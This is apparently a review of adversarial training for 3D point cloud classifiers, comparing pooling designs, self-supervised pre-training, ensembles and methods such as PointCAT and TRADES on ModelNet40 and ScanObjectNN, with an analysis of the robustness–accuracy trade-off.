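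Neither study reports accuracy during training, so a temporary collapse could have gone unnoticed. The size of the perturbation budget could also matter. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 input values, the same number as a CIFAR-10 image, and a shift of 0.05 on axes from −1 to 1 is 2.5% of the range. On images, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255, or 2.4%. The loss curves differently in point cloud networks, so the threshold may differ, but a developer who tries single-step training at 0.05 should test the network with PGD-20 after every epoch. A sharp rise in FGSM accuracy together with a fall in PGD accuracy would reveal a collapse.

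## Which networks and which pre-training gain most from adversarial training?

DGCNN gains the most from adversarial training, which raises its robust accuracy on ModelNet40 from 3.2% to 62.0%. The same training brings PCT to 49.1% and PointNet to 37.9%. Pre-training on a 3D jigsaw puzzle adds about five more percentage points for DGCNN and fourteen for PointNet. Researchers have also changed the pooling step, the source of the point shifts used in training, and the loss, but those gains are harder to compare because most papers use their own attack.

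### Why the pooling step matters

During training, the gradient has to pass back through PointNet's pooling step to reach the per-point network. Sun, Koenig and colleagues argue that max, sum and median pooling each hinder adversarial training, for different reasons.

With max pooling, the pooled feature $g_j$ depends on only one point:

$$\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial f_{ij}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if point } i \text{ has the largest value of feature } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

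where $f_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of point $i$. Each feature therefore learns from one point and ignores the other 1,023. A small shift can also hand the maximum to a different point, which makes the gradient jump.

Sum pooling sends the same gradient to every point, so training is smoother. But it also gives every point the same weight, so the network can't emphasise the few points that distinguish similar objects. If an attack pushes a feature slightly upwards at all 1,024 points, the changes add up. PointNet's clean accuracy was 76.3% with sum pooling and 80.5% with max pooling.

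Median pooling ignores extreme values, but it has the drawback of slowing the attack used in training. If a feature has the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five points, raising the 3 to 10 lifts the median only to 4, because another point becomes the middle one. The gradient depends only on the current middle point, so each of the attack's seven steps makes little progress.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues also tried pooling steps with learned weights. Attention pooling computes one weight per point and applies it to all of that point's features, even if the point matters for only some of them. It did about as well as sum pooling. Sorting each feature's values in descending order works better. The network can then learn a separate weight for each rank, and the result still doesn't depend on the order of the points.

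The table gives robust accuracy on ModelNet40 under a PGD-200 attack with a budget of 0.05, after training with PGD-7. DeepSets and DSS are similar to PointNet, but they mix some pooled information into each point's features before the final pooling.

| Pooling | PointNet | DeepSets | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Sum | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Median | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
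| Attention (best of three types) | 25.4% | 24.8% | 26.1% |
| FSPool (sorts, then takes a weighted sum) | 29.8% | 25.3% | 26.1% |
| SoftPool (sorts, keeps the top 32 points per feature) | 30.1% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| DeepSym | 33.6% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

### How DeepSym works

DeepSym replaces the single weighted sum with a small network:

1. Apply a linear map to each point's features. PointNet's features come out of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so about half of them are zero and have no stable order. The map spreads the values out again.
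2. Sort each feature separately across all points, from largest to smallest.
3. Feed each sorted column of 1,024 values into a five-layer network with layers of 512, 128, 32, 8 and 1 units. All columns share this network, which keeps it small.
4. Pass the outputs, one per feature, to the ordinary classifier.

With suitable weights, the shared network can reproduce max or sum pooling. When the number of points in a cloud differs from the network's input length, DeepSym interpolates along each sorted column to match that length.

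PointNet has 815,336 trainable parameters with max pooling and 1,411,563 with DeepSym. The difference is exactly the size of the shared network with its normalisation layers. A separate linear map on 1,024 features would add another million parameters, so the tested version probably left out the last ReLU instead of adding such a map.

Sorting seems to be what helps, since the extra parameters don't explain the gain. FSPool and the largest attention version each bring PointNet to about 1.86 million parameters but reach only 29.8% and 23.2%, while SoftPool reaches 30.1% with only 355,328. DeepSym's advantage over the other sorting methods is less certain, because it is 3.5 points on PointNet and two single runs of an adversarially trained PointNet can differ by nearly that much by chance.

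The benefit also varies by network. Sun, Koenig and colleagues report an average gain of 10.8 points over the default designs, but they use max pooling as the baseline for all three networks, and DSS uses sum pooling by default. Against each network's own default, the average gain is 9.6 points, and PointNet accounts for more than half of the total gain across the three networks.

A max-pooled PointNet later reached 37.9% with the 2021 recipe, compared with DeepSym's 33.6%. Nobody seems to have combined DeepSym with that recipe, or with DGCNN. There is some reason to expect a gain, because DeepSym kept a lead of 13.6 points when Sun, Koenig and colleagues stopped rotating the training clouds, and its lead over max pooling grew when training used 20 attack steps.

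### PointNet, DGCNN and PCT compared

Sun and colleagues applied their 2021 recipe to all three networks on three datasets. The table gives the robust accuracy.

| Network | ModelNet40 | ScanObjectNN | ModelNet10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 23.7% | 79.7% |
| DGCNN | 62.0% | 30.9% | 86.3% |
| PCT | 49.1% | 20.5% | 80.0% |

DGCNN leads on every dataset, and repeated runs with five random seeds gave nearly the same averages. The paper describes DGCNN's lead as about 15 points on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN. This overstates the lead on ScanObjectNN's real scans, where DGCNN beats PointNet by 7.2 points and PCT by 10.4. PCT clearly beats PointNet on ModelNet40 but falls behind it on ScanObjectNN.

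Adversarial training works on DGCNN, contrary to Sun, Koenig and colleagues' 2020 view that nearest-neighbour layers make it ineffective. The gradient still flows through the features of whichever neighbours the network picks, which is evidently enough for the training to work. Even PointNet++, which relies on farthest point sampling, benefits. In Huang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training cut the success rate of untargeted PGD on PointNet++ from 92.9% to 74.3%.

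### Do local features explain DGCNN's lead?

Sun and colleagues think DGCNN's use of local neighbourhoods helps it learn to discount shifted points. In a sparse cloud, the features of a small neighbourhood capture how smooth the surface is there. If an attack moves one point off a tabletop, the neighbouring points still form a flat surface, so DGCNN can learn to discount the stray point. PointNet lacks this context because it processes each point alone. PCT has the opposite problem, because its attention can spread the effect of a shift in one place to features across the whole object.

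This explanation is plausible, but three networks are too few to establish it. PointNet confines the effect of a shifted point more strictly than DGCNN does, at least until the pooling step, yet it is the weakest of the three on ModelNet40. The explanation therefore has to require both some local context and no global mixing, and only DGCNN meets both conditions.

It's also unclear how well DGCNN meets them, since distant points can become neighbours in its deeper layers. The adapted PCT has local features too, because its two EdgeConv layers each use 32 neighbours, according to the supplement by Sun and colleagues. Its training also used larger batches and a lower learning rate.

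A real attack moves all the points at once, which is harder for DGCNN to handle than the tabletop example. EdgeConv uses the offset from a point to its neighbour. Both points can move by up to 0.05 along each axis, so the offset can change by up to 0.10 along each axis. On an evenly covered sphere of radius 1, a point's 20 nearest neighbours lie within about 0.28 of it, so a coordinated attack can badly distort the local surface. DGCNN may learn to cope with that distortion, but its design doesn't guarantee it.

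In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues added random noise to clouds and compared the features with those of the clean clouds, layer by layer. The difference grew from the first layer to the third, so stacking local layers doesn't by itself dampen a disturbance. They also added a smoothing module to DGCNN and varied its window from 1 to 20 neighbours. Accuracy under a point-shifting attack stayed between 78.2% and 80.2%, with no clear trend. These networks trained on mixtures of clean clouds instead of attacked ones, so the result is only a hint about adversarial training.

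A better test would change one thing at a time. In PCT, each point's attention could be limited to its nearest 32, 128 or 512 points instead of all 1,024. If global mixing reduces robustness, robust accuracy should fall steadily as this number grows. In DGCNN, every layer could use the first layer's neighbour graph, which is based on position. To test the proposed mechanism directly, one could shift a single patch of the object and record how far the change spreads through each network. Each version would need to be trained with several random seeds.

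### Pre-training without labels

Self-supervised pre-training teaches a network a task whose answers the computer can generate from the data itself. Sun and colleagues used three such tasks:

- **Rotation.** The computer turns each cloud to one of 6 or 18 preset orientations, and the network has to name the orientation.
- **Jigsaw.** The computer cuts the cube around the object into 27 or 64 cells and shuffles them. For every point, the network has to say which cell it came from.
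- **Autoencoder.** The network compresses the cloud into 1,024 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild it. The decoder starts from a plane, a sphere or a random blob of points and folds it into the object's shape in two stages. The loss is the Chamfer distance between the rebuilt cloud and the original.

After 250 epochs of pre-training, the network gets a new classification head and goes through the usual 250 epochs of adversarial training, which can change all of its weights. The pre-training can be plain or adversarial. In adversarial pre-training on rotation or jigsaw puzzles, PGD shifts the points to raise the loss on the puzzle. For the autoencoder, PGD shifts them to change the 1,024 numbers as much as possible.

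The table shows the best robust accuracy each task reached on ModelNet40 across its settings. Contrastive pre-training, in the last row, teaches the network to recognise two altered versions of the same object as a pair.

| Pre-training | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 62.0% | 49.1% |
| Rotation | 48.3% | 64.1% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial rotation | 45.7% | 62.9% | 50.8% |
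| Jigsaw | 50.9% | 67.4% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial jigsaw | 52.1% | 65.8% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder | 50.0% | 63.3% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial autoencoder | 49.7% | 62.7% | 50.5% |
| Contrastive | 47.5% | 62.7% | 49.1% |

Jigsaw pre-training works best for all three networks. Choosing the best of many settings by test results tends to overstate the winner's accuracy, but the effect was small here. When Sun and colleagues reran the winning settings with five random seeds, accuracy averaged 51.8% for PointNet, 66.9% for DGCNN and 51.0% for PCT. PointNet also gained at other test budgets, rising from 63.2% to 76.0% at 0.02 and from 25.1% to 43.2% at 0.06.

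Adversarial pre-training is worth the extra computation mainly on real scans. On ScanObjectNN, plain jigsaw pre-training raised DGCNN from 30.9% to at most 35.3%, while adversarial jigsaw raised it to 41.3%. PCT went from 20.5% to 28.7% with adversarial rotation but stayed at about 20% with the plain version. PointNet gained less than two percentage points from any task. On ModelNet40, the plain versions did about as well with much less computation. If PGD-7 makes each epoch take eight times as much computation, plain pre-training adds about an eighth to the total, while adversarial pre-training doubles it.

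Sun and colleagues take the success of jigsaw pre-training as further support for local features, since the network has to recognise small displaced pieces of surface. PointNet's results fit this less well. It has no local features before pooling, so it solves the jigsaw from each point's own features and the pooled vector. But it gains far more on ModelNet40 than the other two networks, and with pre-training it slightly outperforms PCT.

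Every kind of pre-training raised PointNet's accuracy by at least four percentage points, and most raised it by about ten, so part of the benefit may come from starting adversarial training with sensible weights instead of random ones. One could test this by first training the network normally on the classification task, then switching to adversarial training. If that also brings PointNet to around 48%, the puzzle task is responsible for only the last few percentage points.

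### Why joint training can hurt PCT

The self-supervised task can also run alongside adversarial training instead of before it. The two tasks then share most of the network, and each update lowers the sum of their losses:

$$\max_{\sigma \in S} L_{\text{class}}(x+\sigma,\, y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{task}}(x_t,\, y_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the rotated or shuffled cloud, $y_t$ is the answer to the puzzle, and $\lambda$ is 1.

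On ModelNet40, joint training brought PointNet to 46.7% at best and left DGCNN almost unchanged at 62.3%. PCT fell from 49.1% to between 40.9% and 44.3% with rotation or jigsaw.

Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the inputs. Rotating a point cloud changes the input values themselves, whereas rotating a photograph moves its pixels without changing their colours. A quarter turn, for example, takes a point from (0.5, 0, 0) to (0, 0.5, 0). The shared layers therefore have to handle two very different sets of coordinates, even though each set has its own normalisation statistics. In PCT, attention spreads this conflict to every point.

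The autoencoder results support this, since that task uses the same clouds as the classifier and PCT stayed between 48.7% and 49.2% with it. On ScanObjectNN, however, rotation and jigsaw did not noticeably harm PCT, and joint jigsaw training raised DGCNN from 30.9% to 38.9%, a larger gain than plain jigsaw pre-training gave. The conflict seems to matter most on ModelNet, where nearly all objects stand upright and a rotated or shuffled one is very different from the classifier's normal inputs.

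### Ensembles

Attacks on a network pre-trained on one task transfer poorly to networks pre-trained on the others. Sun and colleagues therefore combined three networks of the same design, one pre-trained on each task, by taking the average or the maximum of their class scores. They ran PGD-200 against the ensemble, computing gradients through all three networks.

| Network | No pre-training | Best single network | Best ensemble |
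|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 37.9% | 52.1% | 53.5% |
| DGCNN | 62.0% | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| PCT | 49.1% | 51.3% | 57.9% |

For PointNet and DGCNN, most of the improvement comes from pre-training, and the other two ensemble members add only one or two percentage points. PCT gains more from them. Each ensemble takes three times as much computation to train and run as one of its members.

The networks in an ensemble may not need to be pre-trained on different tasks. When Sun and colleagues attacked one of five networks that differed only in their random seeds, the other four also classified about ten percentage points more clouds correctly than the attacked network. An ensemble of three networks with the same pre-training might do just as well, but the study doesn't include one.

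### PointCAT and PointACL

Huang and colleagues' method, PointCAT, uses a generator network instead of PGD to produce the training shifts. Before each classifier update, the generator trains for four steps to push the shifted cloud's features away from those of the clean cloud and from the typical features of its class.

PointCAT finds these typical features, called a prototype, by starting from random noise and changing it until the classifier scores that class above the others by the widest possible margin. The features of the resulting input become the prototype, which PointCAT updates for every batch.

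The classifier then learns with a contrastive loss. For each cloud $i$, clean or shifted, with feature vector $z_i$, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{s \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_s)/\tau)}$$

where $P(i)$ contains the other clouds of the same class in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences. The loss is low when clouds of the same class have similar features and clouds of different classes don't. A second term pulls each cloud towards the prototype of its own class and away from the others.

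The table gives the success rate of ten-step untargeted PGD on ModelNet40, with an l2 limit of δ = 0.02. The adversarial baseline used four PGD steps per cloud.

| Network | Adversarial training | PointCAT |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| PointNet++ | 74.3% | 53.5% |
| DGCNN | 74.1% | 51.3% |
| CurveNet | 60.5% | 44.3% |

Gains of 15 to 23 points are large, but they depend on the attack. On PointNet, PointCAT cut the success rate of the 2018 attack by Xiang and colleagues from 94.8% to 37.1%. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that choose their own step sizes, PointCAT made almost no difference (63.9% compared with 65.2%). PointCAT may work partly by making the network hard for particular attacks to search, and a PGD-200 test with a budget of 0.05 would help show whether it does.

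*PointACL* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2022) pre-trains a network without class labels, with the aim of learning robust features. The network learns to give similar features to four versions of each object: two with random changes such as rotation and cropping, one with an adversarial shift, and one with only the points where the surface bends most. Because there are no labels to attack, the shift is chosen to make the features differ as much as possible from those of the unshifted cloud. A separate penalty on the difference between the clean and shifted features provides most of the benefit, raising robust accuracy from 11.9% to 25.8%.

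PointACL pre-trains a network without labels, then freezes it and trains only a final linear layer. With this method, PointNet reached 27.5% accuracy under a seven-step attack with an l∞ budget of 0.01. That is better than the 10.3% from the best earlier contrastive method, but well below the 44.5% from ordinary PGD adversarial training with labels.

### Mixed and gradual training

Li and colleagues changed both the network and the training in their 2022 study. Their network, CCN, is a DGCNN with the smoothing modules mentioned above. Each module runs a small filter over a point's list of neighbours, averages the result and adds it to the output of the next layer.

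The AMS training strategy prepares three altered versions of every batch: one with shifted points, one with dropped points, and one that splices pieces of different objects together. It then measures accuracy on the shifted and dropped clouds. If the lower of the two accuracies exceeds half the average clean accuracy so far in that epoch, AMS treats the network as robust enough for now and trains it on clean and spliced clouds. Otherwise, it trains the network on clean, shifted and dropped clouds.

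AMS adds little to ordinary adversarial training against a point-shifting attack. DGCNN scored 90.0% with ordinary adversarial training and 90.8% with AMS, and CCN scored 90.5% with AMS. DGCNN's average over four attacks rose more, from 78.8% to 83.9%, because of its gains against attacks that drop or add points. The point-shifting test is weak, since scores under it are within two points of clean accuracy. The attack searches for the smallest successful shift and evidently often failed to find any.

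Li and colleagues also trained the baseline with BIM, which lacks the random start of standard PGD, at a budget of 0.02. They rejected PGD because they found clouds hard to recognise at a budget of 0.03, though Sun, Koenig and colleagues judged 0.05 acceptable.

Darabi and colleagues add a penalty on mutual information, a measure of how much information the shift carries about the network's output. Two small auxiliary networks estimate this quantity during training. Applying the penalty from the start made accuracy collapse, because the network had to become insensitive to its input before it had learned to classify. Another small network, the curriculum adviser, therefore uses the estimates to set how quickly the adversarial part of the loss gains weight.

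The theoretical case for the penalty is a bound on how much an attack can raise the error rate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta P_e] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(\rho;\, y')}$$

where $\rho$ is the shift and $y'$ is the output on the shifted cloud. But the derivation compares outputs under one shift with outputs averaged over all shifts, not with outputs on clean clouds. If an attacker applied the same shift to every cloud, the mutual information would be zero, yet the network could still fail. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, though the penalty may still be useful in practice.

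For classification, Darabi and colleagues compare their method with Ji and colleagues' hybrid training, which divides each class into equal parts and attacks each part in a different way. Under an attack labelled PGD, accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.7% for PointNet and from 81.4% to 84.7% for DGCNN. That attack is weak, since an undefended PointNet kept 34.3% accuracy under it, compared with 0.3% in Sun and colleagues' tests. Several scores for undefended networks also match those in Ji and colleagues' benchmark, where the attacker can't see the network's parameters.

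The only direct comparison with plain adversarial training is for object detection on driving scenes from the KITTI dataset. The full method raised one detector's average precision for pedestrians under a gradient attack from 57.0% to 66.3%. How much it would add to PGD training for classification is unknown.

### Newer networks

The same tables include Point Transformer, a 2021 network that limits attention to each point's nearest neighbours. It reached 89.1% under the attack labelled PGD, the highest of five networks. Darabi and colleagues credit attention with capturing the relationships between points, whereas Sun and colleagues blame it for spreading perturbations. Both could be right, because PCT's attention, unlike Point Transformer's, covers the whole cloud. However, the attack was too weak, and the training too different, for the result to show whether they are.

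*Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) reports 89.1% accuracy on ModelNet40 under PGD for a model that uses additional text and point prompts. This figure is weak evidence of robustness to norm-bounded PGD. Without the prompts, the same model had 63.8% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under four of the other attacks, so the PGD attack must have been mild. The paper attributes this attack to Liu and colleagues, whose version with surface projection is much weaker than the usual PGD.

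In 2026, Alonso and colleagues tested their regularisation method on five architectures. It improved accuracy under attack by an average of 20.0 points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN. Those gains are relative to standard training and are averaged over several attacks, so they don't show which architecture benefits most from PGD training.

No one seems to have published PGD-200 test results for a large pre-trained point transformer after PGD-7 training at 0.05. Such a model might do well, since Sun and colleagues pre-trained only on the same small datasets they used for classification, and they suspect that contrastive pre-training needs far more data. PCT's gain of only two points on ModelNet40 is a reason for caution. To test this with existing methods, one could fine-tune a large model from its published weights using the 2021 recipe, and compare it with a copy trained the same way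 from random weights.

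## How much accuracy on clean data does the training cost?

With the 2021 recipe, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on ModelNet40 by about one percentage point for PointNet and DGCNN, and by 2.4 points for PCT. DGCNN loses more on real scans. Other studies report changes ranging from a 5.4-point loss on ModelNet40 to a 1.8-point gain, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in training setup.

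### Before and after with the 2021 recipe

The table gives the clean accuracies that Sun and colleagues measured.

| Network | ModelNet40, standard training | ModelNet40, adversarial training | ScanObjectNN, standard training | ScanObjectNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.7% | 87.7% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| DGCNN | 91.5% | 90.6% | 79.3% | 74.4% |
| PCT | 92.1% | 89.7% | 74.2% | 72.4% |

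DGCNN's loss on ModelNet40 is about 22 of the 2,468 test shapes, which is not far from what chance could produce. If one of the two DGCNNs is right and the other wrong on 5% of the shapes, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.45 points from the choice of test shapes alone, before any variation between training runs. PCT's loss of 59 shapes is harder to attribute to chance.

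The loss is small compared with the gain in robust accuracy, which rises from 3.2% to 62.0% for DGCNN. If an attacker shifts a share $q$ of the inputs with the full budget, the two versions of DGCNN do equally well when

$$0.9\,(1-q) = 58.8\,q$$

which gives a $q$ of 1.5%. Above that share, the adversarially trained version makes fewer mistakes overall. The break-even share is 2.6% for PointNet and 4.9% for PCT.

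On ScanObjectNN, the accuracy loss depends much more on the network. PointNet loses nothing, while DGCNN's lead over it shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 4.5. One possible reason is that DGCNN's lead comes from fine surface detail, which PointNet never learned much of and which a shift of 0.05 can destroy. The version of the dataset may matter too. DGCNN's 79.3% is close to the 78.1% that Uy and colleagues got on the hardest version, so Sun and colleagues probably used that one. On cleanly cut objects, *APC* reports a loss of only 0.1 percentage points for DGCNN, though with a different attack.

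Sun and colleagues also trained networks to label the parts of an object, such as the back, seat and legs of a chair. The score for a part is the number of points that both the network and the correct labelling assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. Adversarial training lowered the average score over the parts from 83.2% to 79.2% for PointNet, from 84.2% to 82.9% for DGCNN and from 84.2% to 82.6% for PCT. The attack can move a point near the top of a chair leg into the seat while the point keeps the label "leg", so some of the training labels near the borders between parts are misleading. Classification doesn't have this problem.

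### Why the measured losses differ

Four studies report clean accuracy on ModelNet40 before and after adversarial training.

| Study | Attack in training | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | PGD-7, l∞, 0.05 | 88.7 → 87.7% | Not tested | 91.5 → 90.6% |
| Huang and colleagues | Four steps, l2, δ = 0.04 | 89.3 → 87.4% | 91.9 → 86.9% | 92.3 → 86.9% |
| *APC* | PGD, mixed with clean clouds | 87.6 → 85.9% | 89.1 → 88.5% | 90.1 → 88.8% |
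| Alonso and colleagues | PGD-20, l2, 0.05, half the loss from clean clouds | 90.0 → 89.1% | 91.3 → 92.0% | 91.4 → 91.6% |

Alonso and colleagues' attack is probably too weak to reduce clean accuracy much. They use 2,048 points per cloud, so if their limit of 0.05 applies to the whole cloud, the average change per coordinate is at most 0.0006. They also include clean clouds in the training, as *APC* does, which probably helps to preserve accuracy. *APC*'s own defence, a small network that repairs attacked clouds, had 86.6% clean accuracy on ModelNet40 when its training included clean clouds and 85.6% when it didn't. But Sun and colleagues lost only about one percentage point of clean accuracy on DGCNN without any clean clouds in the main loss, so including them isn't essential.

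The large losses in Huang and colleagues' study are harder to explain. Their CurveNet also lost 4.5 points, falling from 93.8% to 89.3%. Their cosine learning-rate schedule is probably not the reason, because DGCNN lost only 0.7 points with its original cosine schedule in Sun and colleagues' tests.

The l2 limit is a better candidate, because it lets an attacker move a few points far from the object. A network that learns to ignore isolated points may also ignore the tips of thin parts, such as chair legs. But PointNet lost only 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, even though its pooling makes it especially dependent on a few points in the cloud. The size of the cloud could also matter. If Huang and colleagues' cube has edges of 1, the same limit is twice as large relative to the object.

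Tuning accounts for part of PCT's loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered the original version's accuracy by 3.5 points, from 91.9% to 88.4%. With Sun and colleagues' new schedule and EdgeConv layers, the loss was 2.4 points.

Sun, Koenig and colleagues report the lowest clean accuracy for an adversarially trained PointNet on ModelNet40, 80.5% with max pooling. They give no figure for standard training of the same network, but Qi and colleagues' max-pooled PointNet without alignment networks reached 87.1%. Adversarial training therefore probably lowered clean accuracy by six or seven percentage points, far more than in the 2021 study with nearly the same attack.

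The most obvious difference is that the 2020 study randomly rotated the training clouds, whereas the 2021 recipe follows DGCNN's milder changes, such as jitter and translation. Rotation alone can't explain the loss, because PointNet's default training also includes it. But a small network may not be able to both learn objects from many angles and resist an attack. Network size mattered in Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, where adversarial training lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% and a wider one's from 95.2% to 87.3%.

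The choice of pooling step also affects the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the 2020 study, median pooling had the best clean accuracy, 84.6%, and the worst robust accuracy, 7.5%. Sum pooling had lower clean accuracy than max pooling but higher robust accuracy. DeepSym beat max pooling on both, with 82.7% on clean clouds and 33.6% under attack, so a better design can improve both at once.

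### Features that predict the class but don't survive an attack

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that some loss can be unavoidable. In their example, the label $y$ is either +1 or −1, and a classifier sees one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

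Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a small mean $\eta y$, where $y$ is the correct label. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 3,072 weak features, as many as a cloud has coordinates, the average of the weak features has mean $0.05y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so its sign gives the correct label 99.7% of the time. The strong feature alone, with $p = 0.95$, gives the correct label only 95% of the time.

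An attacker who can change every feature by 0.10 shifts the mean of the weak features from $0.05y$ to $-0.05y$. The accuracy of the classifier that averages them falls from 99.7% to 0.3%. The classifier that relies on the strong feature stays at 95%, because that feature is always +1 or −1 and a change of 0.10 can't flip its sign. The robust classifier is therefore 4.7 points less accurate on clean data, and no amount of training data would close this gap.

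Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit for this example. If a classifier's clean error rate is $e$, its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

A similar conflict could arise between desks and tables. Suppose that desks in a dataset usually have tops 0.06 thick, and tables 0.03. A standard network can use this difference to tell them apart. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can make a desktop as thin as a tabletop by moving each face just 0.015, so a robust network has to rely on other features. Alonso and colleagues name sampling density and viewpoint as other fragile cues that point cloud networks tend to use.

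### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) start from a different observation in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. A network fails on an input in one of two ways. Either it gets the clean input wrong, or it gets the clean input right but an allowed shift changes the answer. The robust error is therefore the sum of a natural error and a boundary error:

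$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that an attack within the budget could push across its decision boundary. The formula gives the following split for Sun and colleagues' results on ModelNet40. The boundary errors are lower bounds, since a stronger attack might succeed on more clouds.

| Network and training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
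|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, standard | 11.3% | 88.4% | 99.7% |
| PointNet, adversarial | 12.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| DGCNN, standard | 8.5% | 88.3% | 96.8% |
| DGCNN, adversarial | 9.4% | 28.6% | 38.0% |
| PCT, standard | 7.9% | 89.8% | 97.7% |
| PCT, adversarial | 10.3% | 40.6% | 50.9% |

After adversarial training, boundary error still makes up about three quarters of DGCNN's robust error and about four fifths of PointNet's and PCT's. If DGCNN classified every clean cloud correctly but its boundary error stayed the same, its robust error would still be at least 28.6%.

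Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a simple example to show that a classifier with lower robust error can be much worse on clean data. In their example, strips of width ε along a line alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a strip of the other class, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the points, but no shift can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

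Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x, y;\, \theta) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two lists of probabilities differ. Minimizing the loss on clean inputs reduces the natural error. The divergence is zero when the shift doesn't change the prediction, so minimizing it moves the decision boundary away from the data. The weight β, written as 1/λ in the paper, sets the balance between the two terms.

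Unlike the usual attack, the one inside TRADES ignores the correct label and looks for the shift that changes the prediction most. It starts from a tiny random shift because the divergence between the clean and shifted predictions is at its minimum at the clean input, where its gradient is zero. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from about 49% to about 57%.

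### TRADES and LBGAT on point clouds

Huang and colleagues tested TRADES on point clouds, along with LBGAT, a later method for images that Cui, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2021). LBGAT trains two networks together, the first on clean inputs and the second on attacked inputs. The second network learns to give an attacked input the same class scores that the first gives the clean original. This is meant to pass on the first network's decision boundary and so keep more of its accuracy on clean data.

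The table compares both methods with ordinary adversarial training (AT) on ModelNet40. The attack is untargeted ten-step PGD with δ = 0.02.

| Network | Clean accuracy, AT | Clean accuracy, TRADES | Clean accuracy, LBGAT | Attack success, AT | Attack success, TRADES | Attack success, LBGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.4% | 86.6% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 90.5% | 86.2% |
| PointNet++ | 86.9% | 89.4% | 78.2% | 74.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
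| DGCNN | 86.9% | 90.4% | 84.0% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 71.6% |
| CurveNet | 89.3% | 90.8% | 85.7% | 60.5% | 74.1% | 61.2% |

TRADES recovers 3.5 of the 5.4 points of clean accuracy that DGCNN loses with ordinary adversarial training, and the attack succeeds about equally often under the two methods. PointNet++ does better with TRADES on both clean accuracy and resistance to the attack. CurveNet gains 1.6 points on clean clouds, but the attack's success rate rises by 13.7 points. PointNet does worse with TRADES on both clean accuracy and resistance to the attack.

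LBGAT has the lowest clean accuracy on all four networks, the opposite of what its designers intended. It adds little robustness against untargeted attacks but helps against targeted ones. For example, the success rate of targeted PGD on PointNet was 53.2% with LBGAT and 82.7% with ordinary adversarial training.

These results come from a single setting of each method. Huang and colleagues fixed TRADES at β = 1, which puts relatively little weight on robustness, and trained LBGAT without its optional TRADES term. A higher β might have reduced the attack's success on PointNet and CurveNet, but how much it would lower clean accuracy on point clouds is unknown.

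### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Both theoretical examples assume data in which no classifier can be accurate and robust at once. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is true of real images. In the datasets they measured, images of different classes were generally more than twice the usual attack budget apart. A classifier that is both accurate and robust is therefore possible in principle, and they attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods that fail to find one that also works on new images.

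In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied linear problems in which the best predictor makes no errors with or without an attack. Training on shifted examples could still increase the error on clean data when data was limited, but additional unlabelled data removed this increase.

No one seems to have measured how far apart the classes of ModelNet40 are. This would be harder than for images, because the distance between two clouds depends on how their points are paired, and two random samples from the same surface differ. If the classes are well separated at a budget of 0.05, better training or more data could in principle remove the remaining loss in clean accuracy.

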